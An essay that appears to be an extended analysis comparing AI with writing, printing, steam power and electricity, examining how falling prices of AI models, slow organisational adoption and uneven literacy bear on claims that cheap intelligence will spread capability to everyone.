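# Writing, engines and AI: whether making a capacity cheap spreads capability to everyone

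## The claim that AI will do for intelligence what writing and engines did

Writing lets people keep words and numbers outside their own memory. Engines let them pump, grind, lift and travel with more power than muscles supply. Artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lets them hand over some reasoning and get back text, computer code or an answer. A common argument is that each made a *capacity* (something people can do or have done for them) much cheaper, and that the lower price eventually brought it to people who had gone without. Executives of AI companies use this argument to describe what they are building, and some scholars have worked it out in more detail.

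The inventions to which AI is compared appeared thousands of years apart. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, dates writing to about 3200 BCE and the printing press to the 1450s, and says writing took centuries to spread. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used far less fuel in 1769. Electric motors entered factories in the 1880s and supplied about half the power in American manufacturing by 1920. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

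Economists call inventions of this kind *general-purpose technologies*. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them as technologies that keep improving, come into use across the economy, and prompt further inventions that depend on them. Steam and electricity are the usual examples. *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists about two dozen such technologies going back to the first farmers, including writing and printing. The definition does not require that a technology make its users richer.

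### The electric line, the meter and the clay tablet

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a long version of the claim in June 2026. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) asks readers to picture electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Before it arrived, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand, kept food on ice and ended much of their day at sunset. Afterwards they had light, pumps, refrigerators and radio. Altman and Pachocki concede that the change was slow and that many of the benefits came unevenly. They write that what mattered was what people chose to do with the power once they had it, and they conclude that everyone should be able to use as much AI as they need. One of OpenAI's three stated goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", or artificial general intelligence,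 meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

Altman and Pachocki write that by the end of the twentieth century the average lifespan had grown by about 23 years and average real income by about 50 percent. The income figure is strangely low, since American output per person rose roughly fivefold between 1920 and 2000. The bigger problem is that they credit the gains largely to healthcare, sanitation and living standards, many of which they say electrification "enabled or accelerated", so it is unclear how much a town would have gained from a power line alone.

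Altman had given a more commercial version in March, at an infrastructure summit that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington. He said intelligence would become "a utility, like electricity or water", and people would "buy it from us on a meter", according to Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) reports that in the same talk he said OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and make it "too cheap to meter". The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from the early promotion of nuclear power, but nuclear electricity is still metered in homes. Altman justified building so many data centres by warning that if there is not enough AI to go around, only the rich will have it, according to The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026).

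The words "from us" drew most of the criticism. Tom's Guide collected questions about what happens if a handful of companies control access to advanced reasoning, if better reasoning goes to those who can pay more, or if schools and governments come to depend on private suppliers. The comparison with utilities adds to these concerns, because electricity companies in most rich countries work under price regulation or a duty to connect customers, and sellers of AI have no such duty. Altman did not argue that cheap intelligence would protect workers. He told the summit that capitalism has relied on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance shifts if people find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

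Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue in *Closer to Language than Steam* that writing is a better precedent for AI than the steam engine, because AI works on symbols, as writing does, whereas steam amplified muscle. Scribes in Mesopotamia and Egypt used clay and papyrus to record information that people would otherwise have had to remember, and large-scale trade, law and administration developed with the help of those records. This was an early form of *cognitive offloading*, the use of something outside the head to do mental work. Printing then cut the time needed to produce a book from months or years to hours. Fang, Tao and Li say AI goes further because it generates new text and conclusions, while writing only stores existing ones. They expect AI to spread much faster than steam did because the internet already connects its users and nearly every job involves language.

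The three engineers also put the difference into an equation. A person's cognitive output *P* depends on mental capacity *C*, accessible knowledge *K* and effort *E*:

*P* = *A* · *C*^α · *K*^β · *E*^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

Here *A* is background efficiency, a constant, and the exponents set how strongly output responds to each ingredient. Writing and printing enlarge *K*. AI instead multiplies *C* by a factor η_C and *E* by a factor η_E, which multiplies output by η_C^α · η_E^γ. The extra output from a little more human capacity or effort grows by the same factor. If α and γ are both 0.4 and AI doubles both capacity and effort, output rises by about 74 percent, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

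In Fang, Tao and Li's first equation, AI is a *complement*, something that makes a capacity worth more, as schooling does for books. More AI can never make a person less useful in this equation because it is set up so that AI only multiplies what the person brings. In their second equation, each task goes either to a human or to AI, and total output leaps when AI is much more productive on many tasks. Here AI is a *substitute*, something that does the job in the person's place, and the human share of the work can fall to zero. Which equation fits a person's job matters more for their livelihood than whether AI is more like writing or the steam engine.

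### Renaissance or Industrial Revolution

On 23 September 2026 Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council and used the Industrial Revolution as a warning. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI could be "more like a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or could resemble an industrial revolution "of upheaval and disarray". He said one path led to concentrated power and opaque decisions, and the other to a world in which AI "works for people". He also said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and asked for national and international standards for *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time.

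Altman has also cited the same period as reassurance. He told The Indian Express that people panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution "and they were shockingly wrong", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about the decades of transition and the second about the centuries since. Lichtenberg reports that Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, combined the two ideas when he forecast a "kind of new renaissance" after a shakeout of about ten years.

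Christopher Koopman replied in a Fortune opinion piece two weeks after the speech. He writes as an advocate, since he runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, argues that Altman has the history backwards, because the Renaissance produced great art for patrons and did little for anyone else. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Industrialisation brought the lasting gains. Around 1800 one English child in three died before the age of five, against about one in 200 today. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines at a prince's court, and two bicycle mechanics from Dayton built one four centuries later. Koopman concludes that regulatory standards of the kind Altman wants would protect the existing companies and bring back patronage, whereas progress needs a "diffusion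 story", where *diffusion* means the spread of a technology across people, firms and countries.

Koopman's figures are a good answer to anyone who would rather have skipped industrialisation, but a weaker answer to Altman, because they compare 1800 with the present and leave out the generations in between, who lived through the upheaval Altman was talking about. The wage comparison also has another possible explanation. England's population grew quickly in the sixteenth century and food prices rose with it, which would have hurt builders regardless of who paid for the frescoes. The dates also bear on the whole comparison, because the years from 1475 to 1600 were England's first long period of cheap printed books, and builders' wages bought less bread at the end of it than at the start.

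Altman and Koopman both want ordinary people to have the technology, but they differ over what stands in the way. Altman fears a race that leaves control with a few firms or with nobody. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council the standards should not lock in incumbents. Koopman expects that they will. The Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how particular rules would work.

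### From a lower price to a better life

Several steps separate a fall in price from an improvement in somebody's life, and any of them can fail. In a farmhouse outside the town that Altman and Pachocki describe, the family gets *access* when the power company offers a connection at a price they can pay, whether or not they sign up. Use begins when they wire the house and buy a pump. If the well is good and somebody can repair the pump, nobody needs to carry water any more. The family has then gained a *capability*, which is what a person can actually achieve with a capacity, given their skills, tools and circumstances. The last step is the gain in rest, schooling or income. The family may lose part of that gain, for example to a landlord who raises the rent because the house now has electricity.

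The same steps apply to one of Altman and Pachocki's examples, a person trying to understand a medical bill. A free chatbot gives access to anyone with a phone and a connection, and a patient who types in a question is using it. Capability also requires a correct answer, some way for the patient to tell that it is correct, and an office that handles complaints. The patient gains only if the hospital reduces the bill, and by then the hospital may be using AI to write its refusals.

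At work, the last step is harder to predict. Machines take over some tasks, which economists call *displacement*, while other tasks appear that need people, such as tending motors or, now, checking what a model has written. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat wages and employment as the outcome of a race between displacement and *new tasks*. Even when enough new tasks appear, the displaced workers may not be able to do them. If the new work needs long training, the *skill premium*, the extra pay skilled workers get over unskilled ones, goes up, and average income can then rise while many people lose out.

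### Four meanings of "democratise"

People who expect AI to spread widely often say that it will "democratise" intelligence. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, went through the ways AI companies use the word and found four. Stability AI, an image-generation company, and Microsoft had both used it for getting tools into many hands. Others meant helping more people to build AI, as when over 1,000 volunteers developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A third meaning concerns the money, which the researchers call profits and which others call benefits. The fourth is about who decides. Each has a counterpart in the older technologies:

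| Sense | What spreads | Print or electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The ability to use the product | Reading a printed book, switching on a lamp | Asking a chatbot a question |
| Development | The ability to make or alter the technology | Setting up a press, designing an appliance | Downloading an open model and modifying it |
| Benefits | The money the technology earns | Taxing a power company's profits | Taxing AI firms, or binding them to donate part of very large profits |
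| Governance | A say in the rules | Deciding what printers may publish or where the lines run | Deciding which models companies may release, and to whom |

Success in one row can mean failure in another. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit much from having one, and anybody could use it to design toxins, so a public with a real say might well vote to restrict its use. They conclude that wider use, development and profits are not valuable in themselves but get their value from the consent of the people affected. I think most readers of cheap books would say that goes too far, since nobody voted on whether novels should cost less and cheap novels were a good thing anyway. The narrower point holds, because a company can get its product to everyone without sharing what the other three rows cover.

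Makrehchi finds that pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, whose use spread quickly to almost everyone while production stayed with a few large firms. Altman and Pachocki's plan is most definite about use, promising a personal AGI for every human being. On benefits, it says everyone should have a chance at "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but it names no mechanism. On governance, it supports an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, a summary of one of his speeches, Altman acknowledged that people need agency and collective power as well as tools.

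### A test for historical analogies

Someone who calls AI the new printing press could be comparing the number of copies, the speed of change or the loss of standing by authorities, and each comparison would suggest a different policy. In *AI is (not) the new*, three Google researchers, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), propose a way to make such comparisons precise. They ask where in human practice a technology comes in, on what principle it organises things there, and by what physical or computational means. The place matters because one invention can have different effects in different places. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and its report in newsrooms, but it also reorganised trade in commodity markets and gave rise to modern financial speculation.

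A library's card catalogue and a search engine use very different machinery, but both point the reader to a source. A language model composes an answer instead, which makes it harder to trace a statement to its source.

Their most useful distinction is between *structural* consequences, which follow from how a technology works, and *contingent* ones, which depend on institutions and choices. They argue that print, for example, had the structural consequence of ending the slow build-up of errors from copying by hand, because a press produces thousands of identical texts. The splitting of the Catholic Church in the Reformation was contingent, because it also needed translations into everyday languages and local princes willing to protect the reformers, and a press can print without either.

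The boundary is not always clear, as Qadri and colleagues admit. They class the opacity of language models as structural, then ask whether it might partly reflect decisions not to publish training data or fund tools for looking inside the models. Adrian Johns raised a similar doubt about print in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that early printed copies often differed from one another, and that readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and scholars had worked to make them trustworthy. If Johns is right, the uniformity of printed books came partly from people's work and not only from the press itself.

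By this test, little of the claim about cheap intelligence is structural. Once a company has trained a model, it can answer a great many people at once, in many languages, and each further answer costs far less than the training did. Neither a scribe nor a steam engine bolted to one factory floor could do that. But the technology does not determine what the company charges, whether it sells its best model to everyone, whether people may run copies on their own machines, or how employers divide what they save. Altman and Pachocki's "everyone on Earth" depends on those decisions.

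## How a capacity becomes cheap, and why use lags behind price

Books, steam power and AI all became cheap through a series of improvements, most of which came well after the original invention. It then took decades for cheap steam power and electricity to make much difference to the average worker's output. Whether the same delay will happen with AI depends on what caused it.

### Parchment, paper and print

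Medieval books were expensive because both making the pages and copying the text took so much work. Parchment is made from animal skin, and a large Bible could require the skins of more than a hundred calves. A scribe then needed months to copy the text. Paper, which European mills were making from linen rags by the thirteenth century, made the pages cheaper, but copying was as slow as before. Printing removed most of the copying. Once a compositor had set a page in metal type, the press could print hundreds of sheets from it, which spread the cost of preparing the text over the whole print run.

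In *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated Western Europe's book production by counting surviving manuscripts and correcting for losses. Their figures are about 2.7 million manuscripts for the fourteenth century and about 5 million for the fifteenth. Printers produced roughly 12 million books before 1500 and close to 80 million in the next fifty years. The manuscript totals depend on guesses about how many copies fire, damp and reuse destroyed, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. By these estimates, handwritten books were already multiplying before Gutenberg, as paper got cheaper and universities, lawyers and merchants wanted more to read.

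The economist Jeremiah Dittmar collected early book prices and found that they fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500. In later work, he and Skipper Seabold put the decline at about 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 percent once they allowed for changes in content and format. Part of the decline came from selling plainer books. Competition also lowered prices, which fell by about a quarter in a town when another printer set up there.

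Dittmar noted in 2011 that economists had found no effect of the printing press in national growth figures. But when he compared towns, he found that those that acquired a press before 1500 grew much faster over the following century than similar towns without one. Most Europeans could not yet read, so cheaper books did not benefit them directly.

### What a horsepower cost

Steam became cheap mainly because engines came to need less coal. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the British figures. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. (Crafts gives these figures per year, which must be a slip, because 30 pounds of coal is far too little to supply one horsepower for a year.) High pressure saved coal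 early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall's tin mines, where coal was expensive, but it paid in textile mills only after a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, arrived in the early 1840s.

| Year | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | £20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.4 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
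| 1870 | £8.0 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1910 | £4.0 | 9,659,000 (1907) | 178,000 (1907) |

The costs include fuel, labour, interest and wear. They are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine. They did not change between 1800 and 1830, then fell by four fifths over the next eighty years. American manufacturers' costs fell by just over 80 percent between the 1820s and the 1890s.

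Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, and did not overtake water in the United States until the 1860s. British water power more than doubled between 1760 and 1830 because water was still cheaper than steam in many places. Even in 1870, when steam supplied nine times as much horsepower as water, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Farms and most services apart from transport used hardly any.

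### The price of a fixed score and the price of the best model

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to the October 2026 price list in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, charged $0.15 and $0.60 for its V4.1-Flash model. According to *TSFLab* (2026), OpenAI's own small model, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of Astra's price. Prices vary so widely that a price for "AI" means little without a stated level of quality.

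One solution is to fix a test score and track the cheapest model that reaches it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, does this for five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this at four times the pace at which DNA sequencing became cheaper, six times the pace for computing power and 54 times the pace for electricity in the century up to 1973.

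*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats their most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents, roughly 725 times less. That example is far from typical, since a 13-fold yearly fall would have made the questions only 40 to 50 times cheaper over the same 18 months.

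Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by pricing the whole market, with a technique that statisticians also use for computers. Zhu first estimated a capability score θ for 782 models from their benchmark results, and then fitted an equation to the list price *p* of the models on sale in each month *t*:

log *p* = α + β · θ + δ_t

Here β is how much more buyers pay for extra capability, and δ_t is the price level in month *t* for a model of constant capability. Suppose β is 0.56 and the average model on sale improves by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely models differ) while prices stay the same. The index still falls by 0.56 in natural logarithms, or about 43 percent.

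From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's index fell about 40 percent a year, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent. The whole decline came from better models being released at existing prices. Sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on the market. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

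A 13-fold fall in a year is a 92 percent drop, so the gap between the two estimates is large, and much of it arises because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Zhu averages over every model on sale, including many that few people buy. Zhu also had 2025 usage records for 56 models. Their price at constant capability fell about 7-fold in a year, or about 21-fold when weighted by usage. The weighted figure is in Roodman's range.

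Benchmarks are a weak point for both. Zhu found signs that six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested had leaked into the training data of later models. A model trained on the test questions can score higher than its ability warrants, which makes that ability look cheaper than it is. Without those six benchmarks, Zhu's estimate of the price decline drops to about 29 percent a year, and the margin of error includes no decline. Zhu also tried pricing completed tasks instead of tokens, but the data were too limited to establish a decline.

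The cost of an answer also depends on its length, and recent models often write long chains of reasoning before they reply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, and found that a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To see how much of this came from better methods, they looked at models that anyone may download and run, because competition keeps the prices of those models close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, such models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. Hardware became about 30 percent cheaper a year, and removing that effect leaves a factor of 3.2 (4.6 × 0.7), which they attribute to better software and training.

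Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while prices fall. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that such high costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance drops so quickly afterwards. So people of modest means can get last year's best performance for very little, though this year's best stays expensive.

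A horsepower of steam did the same work in a small mill as in a large one, but a cheap AI model is usually worse than an expensive one. The difference may not matter to a student with a chemistry question, but it may matter a good deal to someone whose opponent in a lawsuit can afford the better model.

### What cheap steam added to growth

A price series does not show how much a country gained from the fall. Crafts worked that out for steam by asking how much more Britain would have spent on the same horsepower at the old cost. In 1870 a steam horsepower cost £8.0 a year, or £7.9 in the prices of 1900. In 1910 it cost £4.0 on the same basis. The saving is £3.9 per horsepower, a fall of 1.7 percent a year, and the calculation for the country is:

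£3.9 × 9.659 million horsepower = £37.67 million = 1.84 percent of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Averaged over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

That small figure leaves out several things. British workers had more engines to work with in 1910 than in 1870, which added 0.09 points a year, and railways added another 0.07. These additions bring steam's total contribution to 0.21 points a year. Crafts did not estimate spillovers, the gains to people who did not pay for the engine. He judged them negligible before 1850 but possibly much larger afterwards, when the American Corliss engine gave factories smooth power that let them grow, and steamships made trade cheaper.

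The method also raises the estimate by applying the full £3.9 saving to all 9.659 million horsepower, though Britain had only 2.06 million in 1870. Applied to the 1870 figure, the saving would have been about £8 million. Most of the later engines ran because power had become cheap, and an owner who would never have paid £7.9 for a horsepower gained less than £3.9 when the price fell to £4.0. Most of the benefit therefore depended on people finding new uses for steam, which takes longer than lowering its price.

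Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. Its contribution thus peaked about eighty years after Watt's engine. By the same kind of accounting, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that the spread of computers was not showing up in the productivity figures.

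A capacity that accounts for a tiny share of spending can have a sizeable effect if its price falls fast enough. If the price falls 40 percent a year, as in Zhu's index, spending of about an eighth of one percent of GDP would match the 0.05 percentage points that Crafts found for cheaper steam (0.40 × 0.125 percent). This calculation assumes buyers value the better models as much as their benchmark scores imply.

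### Mills that stayed with water

Steam spread slowly partly because millers had already spent money on water wheels. In American flour and lumber mills, steam engines and water wheels turned the same stones and saws, so the choice between them depended largely on cost. For *Gaining Steam* (2025), Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues digitised about 80,000 surviving census entries for these mills from 1850 to 1880 and traced individual mills from one census to the next. Early in the period, 29 percent of new mills used steam, compared with 8 percent of surviving mills that had started with water.

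By one estimate, steam lowered the cost of each extra sack of flour by about 9 percent compared with water power, but its fixed running costs were three times as high, so it suited large mills better than small ones. A miller who had built a dam, a pond and a wheel could not easily sell them. Switching to steam cost roughly two months' revenue, and more than nine tenths of that was the investment in water power that the miller would abandon.

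Steam continued to spread slowly even as new mills replaced old ones. Only 2 percent of the mills of 1880 had existed in 1850. New millers often started small and chose water because it was cheaper to set up. If the business grew, they wanted steam, but by then they were reluctant to scrap a working wheel. Hornbeck and colleagues call this *recurring lock-in*. In their simulation, the share of mills using steam reaches 30 percent by 1854 if switching is free, and by 1877 if switching is impossible. The actual path was roughly halfway between the two, so sunk costs explain some of steam's slow spread, but far from all of it.

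Each miller also ignored how using steam would benefit the neighbours. Counties where many mills used steam had mechanics who could install and repair engines, so steam worked better for everyone there. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that a scheme to buy up water wheels in 1850 would have cost 1 percent of the mills' output and produced a net gain of about 11 percent. They estimate that the same scheme would have lost money without those local benefits.

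They then ran the simulation with an imaginary technology that is cheap to install but more expensive to run, the reverse of steam, and kept the switching costs the same. It reached 47 percent of mills, close to its long-run share of half, within a year, while a technology with steam's costs needed 16 years. In their conclusion, they cite cloud computing and large language models as examples of innovations that small firms can adopt without much fixed investment.

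### Motors in factories built for steam

Electric motors faced a different delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces their spread through American factories from 1880 to 1930. In a steam factory, one engine turned iron shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts from the shafts drove the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working. Managers had to put the machines in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

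The first electric factories kept the shafts and belts and replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, the final arrangement, gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It became the usual method only after the First World War. Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machines in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

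Cheaper power gave factories little reason to switch to electric motors. Energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, and everything connected with driving the machines made up less than 10 percent, so even free power would hardly have changed the price of the goods. The gains came from removing the shafts, which let managers line up the machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead, let in daylight, and add a wing without rehanging shafts. A breakdown also stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

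Most factories nevertheless took another two decades to get there. Few owners would scrap a plant that still worked. Toolmakers still sold machines with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 an engineer complained that nothing would really improve until they designed motor and machine together. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and utilities took the lead only in the following decade. Engineers also disagreed about the best layout, and in 1926 one at General Electric still recommended group motors for many jobs. Converting a factory did not raise output by itself, so from 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free, with engineers to work out how best to use them.

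The economic historian Paul David made this the standard explanation of slow technological payoffs in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which suggested that computers would follow the same path. David and Wright report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) that for some three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, and then more than 5 percent a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Thirteen of fourteen industry groups sped up, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

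David and Wright credit other conditions as well as electricity. Utilities cut their prices substantially from about the middle of the First World War. Hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Expensive labour gave managers a reason to get more out of each worker, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them new buildings where they could do so. Without those conditions, the motors might have taken even longer to raise productivity.

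### "AI as normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products companies build on it, people's first use of those products, and the slower changes organisations make to benefit from them. Progress in the laboratory can be extremely fast without speeding up the later stages. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a product that a law firm can rely on. A firm that buys such a product still has to decide who checks its drafts, what to charge for a memo that took ten minutes, and how junior lawyers will learn the trade.

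Narayanan and Kapoor add that where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine and criminal justice, organisations still rely largely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also argue that headlines overstate how quickly people are taking up AI. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most of those users did so only occasionally, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

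Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, reaches a similar timetable by looking at everyday life. Lambert, who works in AI, says the industry is in the first five years of a 50-year spread, a figure that is his judgement rather than a calculation. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary households cheap clothing, sewing machines, indoor plumbing and better lamps, while AI has mostly given them a better search engine and a way to make amusing pictures. The exception is knowledge work, roughly half of the American economy, where he thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity.

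### Whether AI can skip the delay

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than millers took up steam, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily use had more than doubled. That weakens the point about occasional users, which rested on figures from 2024. But people can use a chatbot every day in an office that otherwise works as it did before, so settling the argument about organisations would take evidence on output per worker.

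Official statistics cannot yet show clearly how much AI is adding to growth. In August, Epoch AI (2026) published an analysis that found US GDP growth understated by about 0.3 percentage points, because the figures miss value created by companies that design chips and pay others to manufacture them, chiefly Nvidia. Steam and railways together added 0.38 points a year to British productivity growth in their best two decades, so this one known error could hide an AI effect nearly as large. Correcting the error would not show that AI's customers are getting more done, because the missing value belongs to the firms that supply the hardware.

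AI removes one cause of delay because it does not require a new factory. A firm can rent a model by the token and use it on computers it already owns, so it has no equivalent of a dam to abandon. But the flour mills that Hornbeck and colleagues studied could replace a wheel with an engine and leave the rest of the mill as it was. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated how fast firms acquire a technology, but not how they reorganise around it. In 1919, American factories already had motors for half their machine power, but this had done little to raise their productivity.

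Unlike a dynamo, AI can also help with its own installation. A model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. Stewart reports that spending on AI coding has soared inside OpenAI, and cites an Epoch estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If many of those agents worked on redesigning offices, the work could go much faster than the redesign of factories did in the 1920s. But OpenAI is close to the easiest case, because its products are software and its engineers can often test a change within minutes.

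A further reason to expect quicker results from AI is that it applies to a larger share of costs. Driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of a factory's costs, so cheap power could do little until managers rearranged everything else. In a law firm or an insurance office, most of the cost is salaries for reading, writing and deciding, which is the work that AI does. A cheap model could raise output per worker before anybody redesigns the work, as long as it saves more time than people spend checking its output.

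How much a faster task speeds up the whole process depends on where the time is lost. Suppose an insurance adjuster takes an hour to write a damage report, and AI cuts this to five minutes. If the report then waits three days for a supervisor, the customer gets the money about an hour sooner. To save the three days, the insurer has to let some claims through without a supervisor, and work out which ones, who answers for a wrong payment, and what the regulator will accept. AI could draft a plan for this in an afternoon, but it could not take on the liability, and the supervisors might object to the plan.

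New firms may therefore show the gains first, as they did with steam. An insurer that opens in 2026 can design its claims process around AI from the start, though it still needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it to pay.

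## Who gets access, and how unevenly

The first people to write pressed cut reeds into wet clay, and both cost almost nothing. But learning to write took years of a child's time, which few families could spare and few rulers would pay for. For most of the history of writing, only small minorities could write, even after paper and print had made books cheap. William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that fewer than one in ten people in the Roman Empire could read and write. The historian David Cressy found that when Parliament had Englishmen swear an oath in the early 1640s, more than 170 years after Gutenberg's death, about 70 percent of them made a mark instead of signing.

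### Literacy since 1820

*How Was Life?* (OECD, 2014) estimates that about 12 percent of the world's adults could read and write in 1820. With later UNESCO figures added, the share rises to about 21 percent in 1900, 42 percent in 1960 and 86 percent in 2015. Literate adults became a majority some time in the decade after 1960, roughly 5,000 years after writing was invented.

Early literacy figures are rough. Good records for 1820 cover parts of Europe and North America, but for much of Asia and Africa historians had to estimate literacy from later schooling. European estimates often rest on signatures in marriage registers, which miss people who could read but not write. Modern censuses tend to overcount readers, because they usually take a household's word for who can read. In 2022 and 2023 the OECD tested adults in 31 mostly rich countries, nearly all of which report literacy rates close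 to 100 percent. About 26 percent of those adults could understand short, simple texts at best.

Religion helped narrow the gap in literacy long before governments built schools. Sweden's church law of 1686 required the clergy to make sure everyone could read the catechism. Ministers tested households regularly and could bar those who failed from communion or marriage. By the late eighteenth century most Swedes could read, though many fewer could write. Sweden did not require parishes to run schools until 1842. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant counties in Prussia were more literate than Catholic ones in 1871, and traced the difference to Luther's wish that believers read the Bible for themselves.

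Governments also came to want literate soldiers, clerks and loyal citizens. Prussia ordered children to school in 1763, though enforcement took generations. In 1919 the Soviet government decreed that illiterate people between eight and fifty must learn to read. According to its censuses, literacy among people aged nine to forty-nine rose from about 57 percent in 1926 to 87 percent in 1939. Stalin's officials had good reason to report success, so the true rise may have been smaller.

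Compulsory schooling gets too much credit for literacy in England. By 1840, two thirds of grooms and half of brides signed the marriage register, because parents had been paying for lessons out of their wages. Parliament made attendance compulsory only in 1880, which probably mattered most for children whose parents had not paid for lessons. Literacy stayed low where the state did little. In India, about 18 percent of people could read in 1951, at the first census after independence, compared with 74 percent in 2011.

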